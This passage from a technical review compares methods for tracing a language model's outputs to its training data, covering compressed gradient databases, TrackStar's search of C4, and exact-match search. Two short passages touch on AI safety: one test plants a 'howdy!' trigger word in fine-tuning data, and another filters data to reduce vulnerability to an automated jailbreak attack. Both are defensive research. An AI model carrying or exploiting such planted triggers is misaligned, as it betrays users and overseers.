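Read from right to left, the formula describes how the pretraining example $z$ shifts the pretrained parameters, how much of that shift remains after fine-tuning, and how the remaining shift affects the query. In directions where the fine-tuning loss has high curvature relative to $\alpha$, very little of the shift remains, because fine-tuning would have reached nearly the same parameters without it.

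Bao and colleagues approximate both inverses with EK-FAC, which requires a second fit on the fine-tuning data and doubles the memory needed for the factors.

The measured benefit is modest so far. Bao and colleagues tested whether the scores could find the training texts behind facts produced by BLOOMZ-560m, a fine-tuned model with 560 million parameters. The two-stage formula improved the results only when the damping was small. They also applied it to dolly-v2-3b, an open model with 3 billion parameters, but only as a case study that didn't measure accuracy. The formula still requires a gradient for every pretraining example, so the sweep over the corpus takes as much computation as before.

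## Storing compressed gradients: LoGra, GraSS and LoRIF

EK-FAC does not store training gradients, so each new batch of queries requires another pass over the corpus. Li and colleagues timed scoring on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) with the 233,000 training sequences of WikiText-103. EK-FAC took 20 hours to score 487 queries, while LoGra, which reads compressed gradients from disk, took 211 seconds.

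Building such a database takes one sweep through the training data to compute, compress and save every gradient. A new query then needs only its own compressed gradient and a dot product with each stored record. Hu, Melkonian and colleagues (2025), in *GRASS*, point out that this last step is an ordinary vector search, for which many fast database techniques already exist. The hard part is compressing a gradient with billions of entries to thousands or millions of numbers without making the sweep much slower.

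### Random projection of the whole gradient

The simplest compression multiplies the gradient $g$, which has $p$ entries, by a random matrix $P$ with $k$ rows and $p$ columns. Each entry of $P$ might be +1 or −1, chosen at random. The result $g'=Pg$ has $k$ entries. By the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, a suitably scaled projection very probably preserves the distances between $n$ gradients to within a fraction $\epsilon$ if $k$ is at least of order $\log n/\epsilon^2$. This condition doesn't depend on the number of parameters $p$, so a larger model needs no more numbers per gradient for the same guarantee.

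Park and colleagues used this idea in TRAK in 2023, for image classifiers and for language models such as BERT and mT5. Projection makes the curvature matrix small as well. Methods of this kind estimate curvature from the compressed gradients themselves and score a training example $i$ against a query $q$ as

$$g_q'^{\top}\Big(\frac1n\sum_j g_j'g_j'^{\top}+\lambda I\Big)^{-1}g_i'.$$

The matrix in brackets has only $k$ rows, so a computer can invert it directly. However, the lemma concerns distances between gradients, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't fully justify a product with an inverse matrix in the middle. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether compression preserves the scores.

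Projecting a gradient can take more computation than calculating it. With $k=4{,}096$, the projection takes about 8,200 operations per parameter, while the forward and backward passes on a 1,024-token sequence take about 6,100. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the projection matrix $P$ would also take up 66 terabytes at two bytes per entry.

The TRAK software uses a structured random matrix that it never has to store, which reduces the work to roughly $p\log p$ operations. But it still needs each example's full gradient and processes every entry. When Hu and colleagues ran it on a transformer that generates music, projection alone took 101 to 270 seconds, depending on $k$. An ordinary random matrix for the same model didn't fit in their GPU's memory.

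### LoGra: projecting a layer's inputs and output gradients

Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, avoid forming the full gradient. Their method, LoGra, uses the same structure as K-FAC: a linear layer's gradient is a sum, over the $T$ tokens of a sequence, of outer products of output gradients $d_t$ and inputs $a_t$. Multiplying this sum by one small random matrix on each side gives

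$$P_{\mathrm{out}}\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T}d_ta_t^\top\Big)P_{\mathrm{in}}^\top=\sum_{t=1}^{T}(P_{\mathrm{out}}d_t)(P_{\mathrm{in}}a_t)^\top.$$

Unlike the left side, the right side can be computed without the full gradient, using only the vectors $a_t$ and $d_t$ that the forward and backward passes already produce. LoGra projects these vectors to fewer dimensions, then sums their outer products. This is equivalent to projecting the flattened gradient with the Kronecker product $P_{\mathrm{in}}\otimes P_{\mathrm{out}}$, so LoGra is a structured random projection.

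The layer in the earlier example has 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs. Compressing its gradient to a 64 by 64 matrix, or 4,096 numbers, with an unstructured projection would need a random matrix with 275 billion entries. LoGra uses two matrices with 1.3 million entries in total. For a 1,024-token sequence, LoGra also needs about 50 times fewer multiplications than forming the layer's full gradient.

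Like EK-FAC, LoGra handles curvature one layer at a time, but within a layer it keeps all the couplings between the projected coordinates. Its curvature matrix therefore grows very quickly with the size of the projection. Compressing a layer's gradient to 64 by 64 gives a matrix with 17 million entries, which rises to 4.3 billion at 256 by 256.

Hu and colleagues ran LoGra on a billion tokens of web text using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters. When they kept 4,096 numbers per layer, a single H200 GPU processed 7,367 tokens per second, which comes to about 38 hours for the whole set. Keeping only 256 made almost no difference to the speed, so a smaller projection saves disk space but little time when building the database.

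LoGra can need a lot of disk space. In the GPT-2 comparison, it answered the queries about 340 times faster than EK-FAC, but its database took up 575 GiB, compared with 2.1 GiB for EK-FAC's factors. The database used 2.5 MiB for each 512-token sequence, more than a thousand times the size of the text. LoGra was also less accurate, with a linear datamodeling score (LDS) of 0.312 against 0.394 for EK-FAC.

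### GraSS: leaving out most of the gradient

Per-example gradients often contain many zeros. When a ReLU unit receives a negative input, it outputs zero, and the gradients of the weights leading into it are zero for that token. Different units output zero for different examples, so most of these zeros disappear when an optimiser averages the gradients over a batch. Attribution handles each example's gradient separately, so it can take advantage of the zeros.

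Ordinary projection can't take full advantage of this, because it multiplies every nonzero entry by $k$ random numbers. GraSS uses a sparse version, which adds each entry, with a random sign, to one of $k$ slots chosen at random. For example, suppose the gradient (5, 0, 0, −2, 0, 1) is compressed into two slots. If the 5 goes to the first slot with a plus sign, the 1 to the first with a minus sign and the −2 to the second with a minus sign, the compressed gradient is (4, 2). This takes three additions, one per nonzero entry, regardless of the number of slots.

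For large models, even one addition per gradient entry is slow, so GraSS first selects a small random subset of positions, the same for every example, and projects only those entries. A variant learns which positions to keep. The table shows the effect of each step on the music transformer, with 8,192 numbers stored per example.

| Compression | Time | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK's structured projection | 270 s | 0.401 |
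| Sparse projection | 21 s | 0.386 |
| GraSS: random subset, then sparse projection | 2.7 s | 0.341 |
| Random subset of 8,192 entries only | 0.5 s | 0.147 |

GraSS is hard to combine with LoGra because its sparse projection runs slowly on matrices as small as LoGra's. On GPT-2, using the sparse projection in LoGra raised the compression time from about 21 seconds to more than 130. Hu and colleagues therefore designed FactGraSS, a variant for linear layers. For the example layer, it would pick 128 of the 4,096 inputs and 128 of the 16,384 output gradients, add up their outer products to get 16,384 numbers, and compress those to 4,096 with the sparse projection.

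The headline gain of up to 165% in throughput over LoGra refers to the compression step on the Llama model, which went from 27,292 to 72,218 tokens per second with 256 numbers stored per layer. Compression took only about a quarter of LoGra's total time, so the complete sweep became 17% faster. With 4,096 numbers per layer, a sweep of a billion tokens would take 32 hours instead of 38.

FactGraSS is faster mainly because it ignores most of the layer. Sparse gradients probably don't explain the gain, since Llama's activation function is smooth and rarely gives an exact zero, and the running time of FactGraSS depends on how many positions it keeps, not on their values.

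This did little harm in the one language-model test that involved retraining. On GPT-2 with 4,096 numbers per layer, the LDS was 0.234 for LoGra, 0.236 for FactGraSS, and 0.239 for a random subset of inputs and output gradients with no further projection. With 256 numbers per layer, the random subset scored slightly lower than LoGra, at 0.103 against 0.119. Hu and colleagues say they have no theory for why random subsets work so well, and the music transformer results show that they don't always.

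For Llama itself, they give only a hand-picked example. After filtering out error messages and other outliers with very large gradients, they chose the most relevant text from the top ten for the prompt "To improve data privacy". The text was about jailed journalists and mentioned the privacy policies of news websites.

### LoRIF: storing two vectors instead of a matrix

FactGraSS stores as many numbers as LoGra, so it doesn't make queries any faster. In a test with 1,000 queries on GPT-2, Li and colleagues found that LoGra spent 96% of its 211 seconds loading gradients. Their method, LoRIF, makes the stored records smaller.

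LoRIF starts from LoGra's projected gradient for a layer, which is a small matrix, and replaces it with the closest product of two vectors, $uv^\top$. Such a product has rank one. If the projected gradient is 32 by 32, it contains 1,024 numbers, while $u$ and $v$ contain 32 each, so LoRIF stores 64. That is a sixteenth of the space. It can also compare two gradients without rebuilding either matrix, because

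$$\langle uv^\top,\,xy^\top\rangle=(u\cdot x)(v\cdot y).$$

This takes 65 multiplications instead of 1,024.

The saving grows with the size of the matrix. A 192 by 768 projection has 147,456 entries but needs only 960 numbers at rank one, about 154 times fewer.

However, a rank-one approximation loses a good deal of information. For example, if a gradient has 3 in the top left corner, 1 in the bottom right and zeros elsewhere, its best rank-one approximation keeps the 3 and drops the 1. This preserves 90% of the gradient's squared size, but a query that matches only the bottom right corner now gets a score of zero. Real gradients lose more. In GPT-2, rank one kept about 38% of the squared size in attention layers and 30% in MLP layers. The figures were almost the same for OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, but rose to 74% and 55% for the 70-billion-parameter Apertus-70B.

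Li and colleagues accept this loss because the storage saved allows a much larger projection. They found that, for a given amount of storage, enlarging the projection improved accuracy more than raising the rank did.

A larger projection brings back the problem of curvature. For a GPT-2 layer with 147,456 projected entries, the curvature matrix would take up 87 GB in 32-bit precision. LoRIF never forms it. Let $G$ be the matrix with one row for each training example's projected gradient, so that the damped curvature is $G^\top G+\lambda I$. A truncated singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the $r$ directions in which the rows of $G$ vary most, collected in a matrix $V$, and their singular values $\sigma_i$. Then $G^\top G$ is approximately $V\Sigma^2V^\top$, where $\Sigma$ is the diagonal matrix of singular values. The Woodbury identity, a formula for inverting a simple matrix plus a low-rank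 one, gives

$$(V\Sigma^2V^\top+\lambda I)^{-1}=\frac1\lambda\Big[I-V\,\mathrm{diag}\Big(\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_i^2+\lambda}\Big)V^\top\Big].$$

Along a direction that the SVD keeps, this multiplies the gradient by $1/(\sigma_i^2+\lambda)$, which is the correct damped inverse. Along all other directions it multiplies by $1/\lambda$, as if the curvature there were zero. With $\lambda=1$, a discarded direction whose curvature is 3 gets a weight of 1 instead of 1/4. The approximation works well if the discarded curvatures are small compared with the damping. With $r=4{,}096$, the matrix $V$ for this layer takes 2.4 GB instead of 87 GB.

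### How much accuracy a larger database buys

The GPT-2 experiments by Li and colleagues give the clearest measurements of the trade-off. They trained five models on each of 100 random halves of WikiText-103 and compared the methods at several projection sizes. The second column gives the size of the projected gradient as a share of the original, before any rank reduction.

| Method | Projection | LDS | Storage | Time for 487 queries |
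|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoGra | 1/1,024 | 0.137 | 36 GiB | 16 s |
| LoRIF, rank 1 | 1/256 | 0.139 | 4.1 GiB | 2.9 s |
| LoGra | 1/256 | 0.214 | 144 GiB | 56 s |
| LoRIF, rank 1 | 1/16 | 0.207 | 17 GiB | 26 s |
| LoGra | 1/64 | 0.312 | 575 GiB | 211 s |
| LoRIF, rank 32 | 1/16 | 0.343 | 511 GiB | 287 s |
| LoRIF without rank reduction | 1/16 | 0.388 | 2,298 GiB | 1,548 s |
| EK-FAC | none | 0.394 | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours |

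Each time LoGra's database grew fourfold, its LDS rose by 0.08 to 0.10. To come close to EK-FAC, a database had to keep a sixteenth of every gradient at full rank, which took more than 2 terabytes for a corpus whose text would fit on a memory stick. Compressing gradients to a few thousand numbers per layer therefore makes attribution considerably less accurate, even though the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma might suggest otherwise.

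LoRIF's advantage over LoGra depends on how much accuracy the user needs. At an LDS of about 0.14 or 0.21, LoRIF used just over one-ninth of the space LoGra did. At the high-accuracy end of the comparison, it used only 11% less space, answered queries more slowly, and took 6 hours to build, compared with 37 minutes for LoGra. Most of LoRIF's loss of accuracy comes from the rank reduction. With a 1/256 projection, its LDS was 0.208 with only the truncated SVD and 0.141 with only the reduction to rank one.

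Curvature matters as well. A plain dot product of gradients, which ignores it, had an LDS of just 0.058 with the same 575 GiB of storage as the best LoGra setting. Li and colleagues also removed 50 examples, one at a time, from a small training set of 1,024 and retrained with 50 random seeds for each removal. LoRIF's scores had a rank correlation of 0.397 with the measured leave-one-out effects, compared with 0.365 for LoGra's.

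Repeated retraining was impractical for larger models, so Li and colleagues used the tail-patch score instead. They took the highest-ranked training examples for a query, trained the finished model on them for one step, and measured how much the probability of the query's answer rose. On GPT-2, this score agreed closely with LDS for the gradient-based methods. But it measures the effect of one extra step on a handful of examples, which a gradient method can predict much more easily than the result of training without them.

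| Model and method | Tail-patch score | Storage | Time for 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, LoGra | 0.55% | 1,639 GiB | 782 s |
| OLMo-3-7B, LoRIF, small | 0.50% | 81 GiB | 36 s |
| OLMo-3-7B, LoRIF, large | 0.99% | 647 GiB | 470 s |
| Apertus-70B, LoGra | 0.18% | 1,815 GiB | 1,088 s |
| Apertus-70B, LoRIF, small | 0.26% | 334 GiB | 223 s |
| Apertus-70B, LoRIF, large | 0.39% | 1,335 GiB | 844 s |

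The OLMo database covered 2.2 million fine-tuning examples, truncated at 1,024 tokens, and the Apertus database covered 3.8 million, truncated at 512. Neither included pretraining data. Building the databases took about 70 hours on one H200 for OLMo and 180 to 200 hours on two H200s for Apertus. The gradient sweep took nearly all of that time.

If storage and time grew in proportion to corpus size, the small OLMo setting would need about 6 terabytes for a pretraining corpus of 156 million sequences, and the sweep would take one GPU about 200 days. That much storage is manageable, so after LoRIF the main obstacle is the sweep's running time. PRISM, a language model built from prototypes, goes further by caching sparse records instead of projected gradients.

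### Using only part of the network

RISE shortens the sweep by using only the output layer, which turns the model's final hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Ran, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution*, make use of the fact that this layer's gradient at position $t$ has a very simple form:

$$r_th_t^\top,\qquad r_t=p_t-e_{y_t}.$$

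Here $h_t$ is the final hidden state, $p_t$ the vector of predicted probabilities, and $e_{y_t}$ a vector with a 1 for the token that came next and zeros elsewhere. A forward pass provides all of these, so RISE needs no backward pass.

The error vector $r_t$ has an entry for every token in the vocabulary, but most are tiny. Keeping the entries for the 128 most likely tokens and the correct token preserved 99.6% of the vector's squared norm while covering 0.24% of the vocabulary. RISE compresses the kept entries by assigning each one a random slot and sign, much as GraSS does.

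Comparing these errors directly favours texts that use the same words. RISE therefore adds a second signal, $W^\top r_t$, where $W$ is the output layer's weight matrix. This signal expresses the error as a direction in the space of token embeddings, where words with similar meanings tend to be close together. In a small demonstration with the query "The cat is sleeping on the blanket", the second signal moved "Feline dozing on coverlet" from sixth place to fourth, ahead of two texts about cat food and blanket sales.

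The resulting records are very small. For 5,000 examples and OLMo-3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, the smallest RISE index took up 6.2 MB, and a query took 64 milliseconds. With TrackStar, a projection method designed for searching pretraining corpora, the index took up 1.1 GB, and a query took 3.7 seconds.

RISE's accuracy figures also look good, though they don't measure the effect of retraining. In the main test, Ran and colleagues fine-tuned models on data in which some examples contained the trigger word "howdy!", then checked whether RISE ranked those examples first. On Pythia-6.9B, RISE scored 0.998 out of 1 and TrackStar scored 0.795. In tests without a trigger word, RISE was slightly behind TrackStar at separating financial from medical texts, and slightly behind another gradient method at separating good text from junk.

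When Ran and colleagues added a million web documents to the pool, only 5.9% of RISE's top ten results contained the trigger, "howdy!", compared with 3.0% for a standard keyword search. The test counted a result as correct if it contained the trigger, so an exact search for "howdy!" would have found every correct document.

RISE also leaves out most of the gradient. Ran and colleagues estimate that the output layer typically holds about 30% of the squared gradient in large models, which is a large share for one layer. Grosse and colleagues found the more abstract influences in the middle layers, which RISE captures only through their effect on the final hidden state.

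In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) simplified LoRIF by dropping the curvature and computing gradients only for the last four transformer blocks. They stored 32 by 32 projections at rank one. This let them process all 939,343 examples of a fine-tuning dataset in about an hour on eight H100 GPUs.

They wanted to find harmless-looking examples that make a model less safe. They removed the 20% of examples whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers, and models trained on the rest were up to 22% less vulnerable to an automated jailbreak attack. In their own tests, the size of the projection had little effect on accuracy.

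The apparent conflict with the GPT-2 results comes from a difference in tasks. Reddy and colleagues needed only a rough ranking, averaged over many unsafe answers, to pick out a fifth of a dataset. LDS requires the scores for a single query to predict small differences between retrained models. A database that is good enough for filtering may therefore be much too coarse for identifying the document that led to a particular sentence.

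### What the software libraries measured

Two software libraries from 2026 offer several of these methods and provide further measurements of the resources they need. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) describe *Bergson*, a library that stores gradients on disk and can search them with an approximate nearest-neighbour index, which avoids comparing the query with every record. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on WikiText and retrained it 400 times to check the scores. TrackStar, with 1,024 numbers for each weight matrix, had an LDS of 0.184, while uncompressed EK-FAC had 0.257. The two methods also treat curvature differently, so compression may not account for the whole gap.

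Bergson can also skip the database and score each training gradient during the sweep. This needs no compression and little storage, but it works only for queries that are ready before the sweep begins.

*DATTRI-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) focuses on speeding up the sweep itself. Its library can either form a layer's gradient or keep the inputs and output gradients separately. Both options give exactly the same scores, and the library estimates which one needs fewer operations. For the layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, the separate vectors take up less space for sequences of up to about 3,300 tokens. But comparing two 512-token sequences using the separate vectors takes about 80 times as many operations as comparing two gradients that have already been formed. Forming the gradients therefore saves computation when each one is used in many comparisons.

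Liu and colleagues measured the new library's throughput at 3.2 times that of the fastest competing library, on average. Part of the advantage over Bergson came from compression, because Bergson's EK-FAC worked with full-sized curvature factors. The comparison with LogIX, the library from Choe and colleagues, was fairer because both libraries used 64 by 64 projections. The new library was 3.8 times faster than LogIX on average for K-FAC and EK-FAC, on models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. It also ran on a model with 110 billion parameters using four H200 GPUs, but this run tested speed on 512 training sequences and didn't check the scores.

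Where they did check accuracy, keeping more of the gradient again helped. They tested a method that follows each example's effect through the later steps of training, and stored either 512 or 8,192 randomly chosen gradient entries per layer. Storing 8,192 entries predicted leave-one-out effects better on all three models they tried, the largest with 7 billion parameters, but took two to three times as long.

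A developer could avoid a separate sweep by saving gradients while the model trains. Quirke and colleagues estimate that this makes training 17% slower. However, these gradients come from earlier versions of the parameters, so they suit TracIn better than an influence function.

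## Searching a whole pretraining corpus: TrackStar on 160 billion tokens

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) built a gradient database for a model's entire pretraining corpus. They trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on two passes through C4, a collection of English web text with 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. Their method, TrackStar, compares each query with every passage, so it doesn't need to sample the corpus or apply the keyword filter that Grosse and colleagues used.

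### How TrackStar scores a passage

TrackStar turns the gradient of every passage and every query into a much shorter vector $G$, and the score is the cosine of the angle between two such vectors:

$$G(z)=R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla L(z)}{\sqrt V},\qquad \mathrm{score}(z,q)=\frac{G(z)\cdot G(q)}{\|G(z)\|\,\|G(q)\|}.$$

$V$ holds the average squared gradient of each parameter. Dividing each gradient by the square root of $V$ stops a few parameters with unusually large gradients from dominating the comparison. This optimiser state correction needs little extra work, because Adafactor, the optimiser that trained the model, already keeps these averages. The correction amounts to using only the diagonal of the Hessian.

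$P$ is a two-sided random projection of the kind LoGra uses. Chang and colleagues group the model's 32 layers into eight blocks, handle attention and MLP weights separately, and compress each of the 16 resulting gradients to a 64 by 64 matrix. Each passage is then represented by 65,536 numbers, about 1/120,000 of the model's parameter count.

$R$ corrects for curvature among the compressed gradients. With $R^{-1/2}$ applied to both vectors, $R^{-1}$ stands between the two gradients, as the inverse Hessian does in the influence function. The new element is that $R$ mixes two matrices,

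$$R=\lambda R_{\mathrm{eval}}+(1-\lambda)R_{\mathrm{train}},$$

one computed from the queries' gradients and the other from those of the training passages. Queries for the same task share a template, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:", and with $R_{\mathrm{train}}$ alone many top results merely resembled the template.

Suppose a query's gradient is (10, 1), where the 10 comes from the template and the 1 from the fact. A passage that only resembles the template has gradient (1, 0) and a cosine of 0.995 with the query, while a passage that states the fact has gradient (0, 1) and a cosine of 0.10. If the queries' average squared entries are 100 and 1, and $R$ consists of $R_{\mathrm{eval}}$ alone, $R^{-1/2}$ divides the first entry by 10. The query becomes (1, 1), and both passages score 0.71. For C4, Chang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.99, which weakens roughly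 1,000 of the 65,536 directions. When no known task defines what the queries have in common, they use $R_{\mathrm{train}}$ instead.

Taking the cosine removes the magnitude of the gradients, so long passages no longer rank highly just because their gradients are large. It also makes TrackStar favour passages that affect the query specifically over those with the largest estimated leave-one-out effect. For example, if the query gradient is (1, 0), a passage with gradient (3, 4) has three times the dot product of a passage with gradient (1, 0), but a cosine of 0.6 instead of 1.

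### Storage and computation

The database takes up 87 terabytes, over a hundred times as much space as the text. A drive that reads 10 GB per second would read it all in about two and a half hours, and a single pass could serve thousands of queries.

Chang and colleagues report only that computation grows in proportion to the size of the model and the corpus. Computing gradients over the whole corpus once should alone take about half as much computation as training did, since the model trained on the corpus twice.

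Storage also limited accuracy. At 65,536 stored numbers per passage, results had almost stopped improving for the models with 154 million and 1 billion parameters but were still improving for the 8-billion-parameter model.

### Searching for the sources of 5,415 facts

To test TrackStar, Chang and colleagues used 5,415 facts from T-REx, a dataset of facts extracted from Wikipedia. They chose facts whose two names appear together in anywhere from fewer than ten C4 passages to hundreds of thousands. Each query consisted of a prompt and the correct answer, even if the model would have answered differently. The 8-billion-parameter model answered 32.4% of the full set of prompts correctly.

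The TrackStar experiments searched two collections. The first held 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia abstracts, with labels showing which sentences state each fact (an average of 2.5 sentences per fact). The second was C4, which has no such labels, so a separate language model judged whether a passage stated the fact. In a manual check of 200 passages, 13% of the model's acceptances and 11% of its rejections were wrong.

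The baselines included two ordinary search methods that don't use the model: BM25, a keyword search similar to TF-IDF, and Gecko, which compares numerical representations of meaning. For each method, Chang and colleagues measured how often at least one of the top ten results stated the fact. They also averaged the top ten results' tail-patch scores (the rise in the correct answer's probability after one extra training step on a result).

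| Method | Wikipedia: fact found in top ten | Wikipedia: tail-patch | C4: fact found in top ten | C4: tail-patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 77.3% | 0.41% | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko | 79.4% | 0.31% | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TRAK | 0.1% | −0.02% | not tested | not tested |
| TrackStar | 49.6% | 0.90% | 51.5% | 2.11% |
| Sentences labelled as stating the fact | – | 0.52% | – | – |

Ordinary text search was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but training on TrackStar's results raised the answer's probability more than twice as much as training on the text search results. Even training on sentences labelled as stating the fact raised it less than training on TrackStar's results.

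TRAK's results show that a small test can be misleading. With only 300 wrong candidates per fact, TRAK had a mean reciprocal rank (the average of one divided by the position of the first correct result) of 0.401. Among all 19.6 million sentences, this fell to 0.001. A correction that TRAK applies to whole examples caused part of the drop. Applying it token by token raised the score to 0.122.

### What each correction adds

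Chang and colleagues also tested partial versions of TrackStar on the Wikipedia sentences. All of them used projected gradients.

| Corrections applied | Fact found in top ten | Tail-patch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4% | 0.35% |
| Normalisation | 35.8% | 0.65% |
| Normalisation and optimiser state | 41.3% | 0.71% |
| Normalisation and ordinary $R$ | 39.9% | 0.85% |
| Normalisation, optimiser state and ordinary $R$ | 40.6% | 0.87% |
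| TrackStar: normalisation, optimiser state and mixed $R$ | 49.6% | 0.90% |

Normalisation matters most of TrackStar's components. On C4, removing $R$ reduced the share of facts found from 51.5% to 39.3%, and removing normalisation as well reduced it further to 1.5%. The optimiser correction adds very little once the ordinary $R$ is used. Mixing the queries into $R$ makes TrackStar considerably better at finding text that states the fact, but hardly changes the tail-patch score.

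### Supporting text and influential text

The fact-tracing results show that the texts that support an answer often differ from those that influence it. A supporting text states or implies the answer, which anyone can check by reading it. Influence is a change in how likely the model is to give the answer, and it depends on the model and the rest of its training data.

Many of TrackStar's top passages seem to teach the model something more general than the fact in the prompt. For the prompt that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top result was a biography of a different Alemayehu, a professor who writes about Ethiopian human rights. This biography could strengthen an association between the name and Ethiopia, from which the model might guess the capital. For the prompt that Disneyland is named after Walt Disney, the top result explained that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw.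 Other results were noise, such as a comedy podcast returned for a prompt about the city where Cadillac was founded.

This matters for debugging. Chang and colleagues used TrackStar to trace 1,592 model answers that the dataset marked wrong. For 28.5% of them, it found a passage supporting the model's answer, and many of those answers turned out to be acceptable. For instance, the dataset lists Ricky Gervais as a comedian, while the model called him an actor. More often, the passages matched only part of the prompt or answer, which suggests that the model was guessing from associations.

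However, the tail-patch score doesn't show where the model learned a fact. Training on one more copy of a familiar text, such as the opening line of *Anna Karenina*, barely changes the model's predictions, even if the model learned the text from earlier copies. The score also favours gradient methods. TrackStar did worse than EK-FAC in the retraining test that Quirke and colleagues ran on GPT-2.

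The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that supporting text can have little influence than that TrackStar finds the true causes. Li and colleagues saw a similar split on OLMo-3-7B while testing LoRIF. Texts found by comparing the model's internal representations looked relevant but had a much lower tail-patch score than texts found by gradient methods. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, the gap between influence and support narrowed as models grew and trained for longer, because TrackStar found supporting sentences more often.

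### When a missing source is an error

TrackStar may miss some supporting passages that did influence the model. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* by fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as made-up functions that always return the same value. The model could have learned these facts only from the documents that state them.

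In a test with 50 facts about functions, TrackStar recovered less than 35% of the right documents in every setting. EK-FAC recovered 70% when each fact had one document and 45% when each had fifty. BM25 did well throughout, helped by the distinctive function names, but its success depends on such clues. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) found in *DATE-LM* that attribution methods beat BM25 on a factual task with less word overlap.

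Yu and colleagues traced the failures to the way gradients add up over a document. Only a few tokens carry the fact, and a well-trained model already predicts them confidently. If $p$ is the probability of the correct token, then

$$\nabla(-\log p)=(1-p)\,\nabla\!\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right).$$

The left side is the gradient of the usual loss. The factor $1-p$ reduces a token's contribution to a hundredth of its log-odds gradient when $p=0.99$, but only to half when $p=0.5$. The tokens that state the fact can therefore be outweighed by less predictable ones.

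Yu and colleagues tried two remedies: dropping the factor $1-p$, and averaging only the ten highest token scores in each document. They tested these on the plain gradient dot product, using misleading documents that copied the query's format. Recall was 0.01 with neither remedy, 0.35 without the factor, 0.30 with only the top tokens, and 1.00 with both remedies.

Without the factor, the score no longer describes a training step on the finished model, where a token the model predicts confidently has little effect. Dropping it may still help, partly because the same token had a larger effect earlier, before the model had learned the fact. Yu and colleagues also found that the change improved results in retraining tests on real facts, so the benefit goes beyond text retrieval. They didn't run these tests on a pretraining corpus, but C4 passages can be 2,048 tokens long, and a fact stated in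 one sentence could easily be lost there in the same way.

### OLMoTrace: exact matches in a few seconds

Text search can cover much more data if it doesn't use the model at all. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a public tool from the Allen Institute for AI that finds passages in a model's response that appear word for word in the model's training data. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters, the tool searches all 4.6 trillion training tokens, nearly 29 times as many as C4 contains.

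The search relies on a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. In the corpus "the cat sat on the mat", the entry "sat on the mat" comes just before "the cat sat on the mat". A search for "sat on the sofa" falls between these two entries. The longest match must begin at one of them, so comparing both with the search text finds "sat on the". Even in a corpus of trillions of tokens, each lookup takes about 40 steps.

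OLMoTrace repeats this from every position in the response and discards matches that lie inside longer ones. It keeps the matches made up of the rarest words, about one for every 20 tokens of the response. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each match and ranks them with BM25. For responses averaging 458 tokens, search and retrieval took 4.46 seconds on a machine without a GPU. The index fits on 40 terabytes of disk, less than half the size of TrackStar's database.

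OLMoTrace uses only the text of a response, so it would give the same results if a person had written it. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the output, or even as evidence for it. A common phrase can match a document unrelated to the answer. In their evaluation, GPT-4o judged 63.3% of the top documents relevant.

Exact matching also fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports preliminary tests on code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contained a changed name. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, its mean reciprocal rank was 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a competing method's, because each changed name breaks the match.

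### DataDignity: finding sources when the wording changes

Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, built a controlled test of source finding in which shared words help less. They generated 3,537 encyclopedia articles about things that don't exist, then continued pretraining nine open models (1 to 8 billion parameters) on the articles and rewritten versions of them. Each article came with five questions that the models never saw in training. The candidate sources also included "anti-documents", which keep an article's topic and much of its wording but remove or alter the facts needed for the answers.

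The test compared eleven text-search baselines with two new methods. The first, SteerFuse, combines text similarity with a comparison of the model's internal state as it reads a document and the output-layer vectors for the words in its answer. The second, ScoringModel, is a small neural network trained to match responses to their sources, with anti-documents among its negative examples. The table gives the percentage of responses for which a correct source appeared in the top ten, averaged over the nine models.

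| Form of the question | Best text search | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Key words replaced by unrelated ones | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
| Set inside a role-play | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
| Asked indirectly | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |

Even the best method found a source for fewer than one in five indirect questions. ScoringModel also had the advantage of training on responses with known sources, which an auditor would rarely have. Those responses came from 80% of the articles, and the test used the remaining 20%. The baselines didn't include BM25, the strongest method at finding supporting passages in C4.

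DataDignity tests whether a method can find supporting text. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier caution that a high rank doesn't prove a document caused the response. The models trained on paraphrases as well as the original articles, and any version that preserved the facts counted as correct. A method could therefore get a perfect score without identifying which version the model had learned the fact from.

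## Replacing gradients and Hessians with cheaper signals: STRIDE and its alternatives

TrackStar computes a gradient for every passage, while text search needs no gradients but doesn't take the model into account. Several newer methods use signals that take less computation than a gradient but still reflect what training does to the model. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effects of groups of training examples, then infers the individual effects from those. It needs no per-example gradients with respect to the model's parameters and no inverse Hessian.

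### Imitating training on subsets

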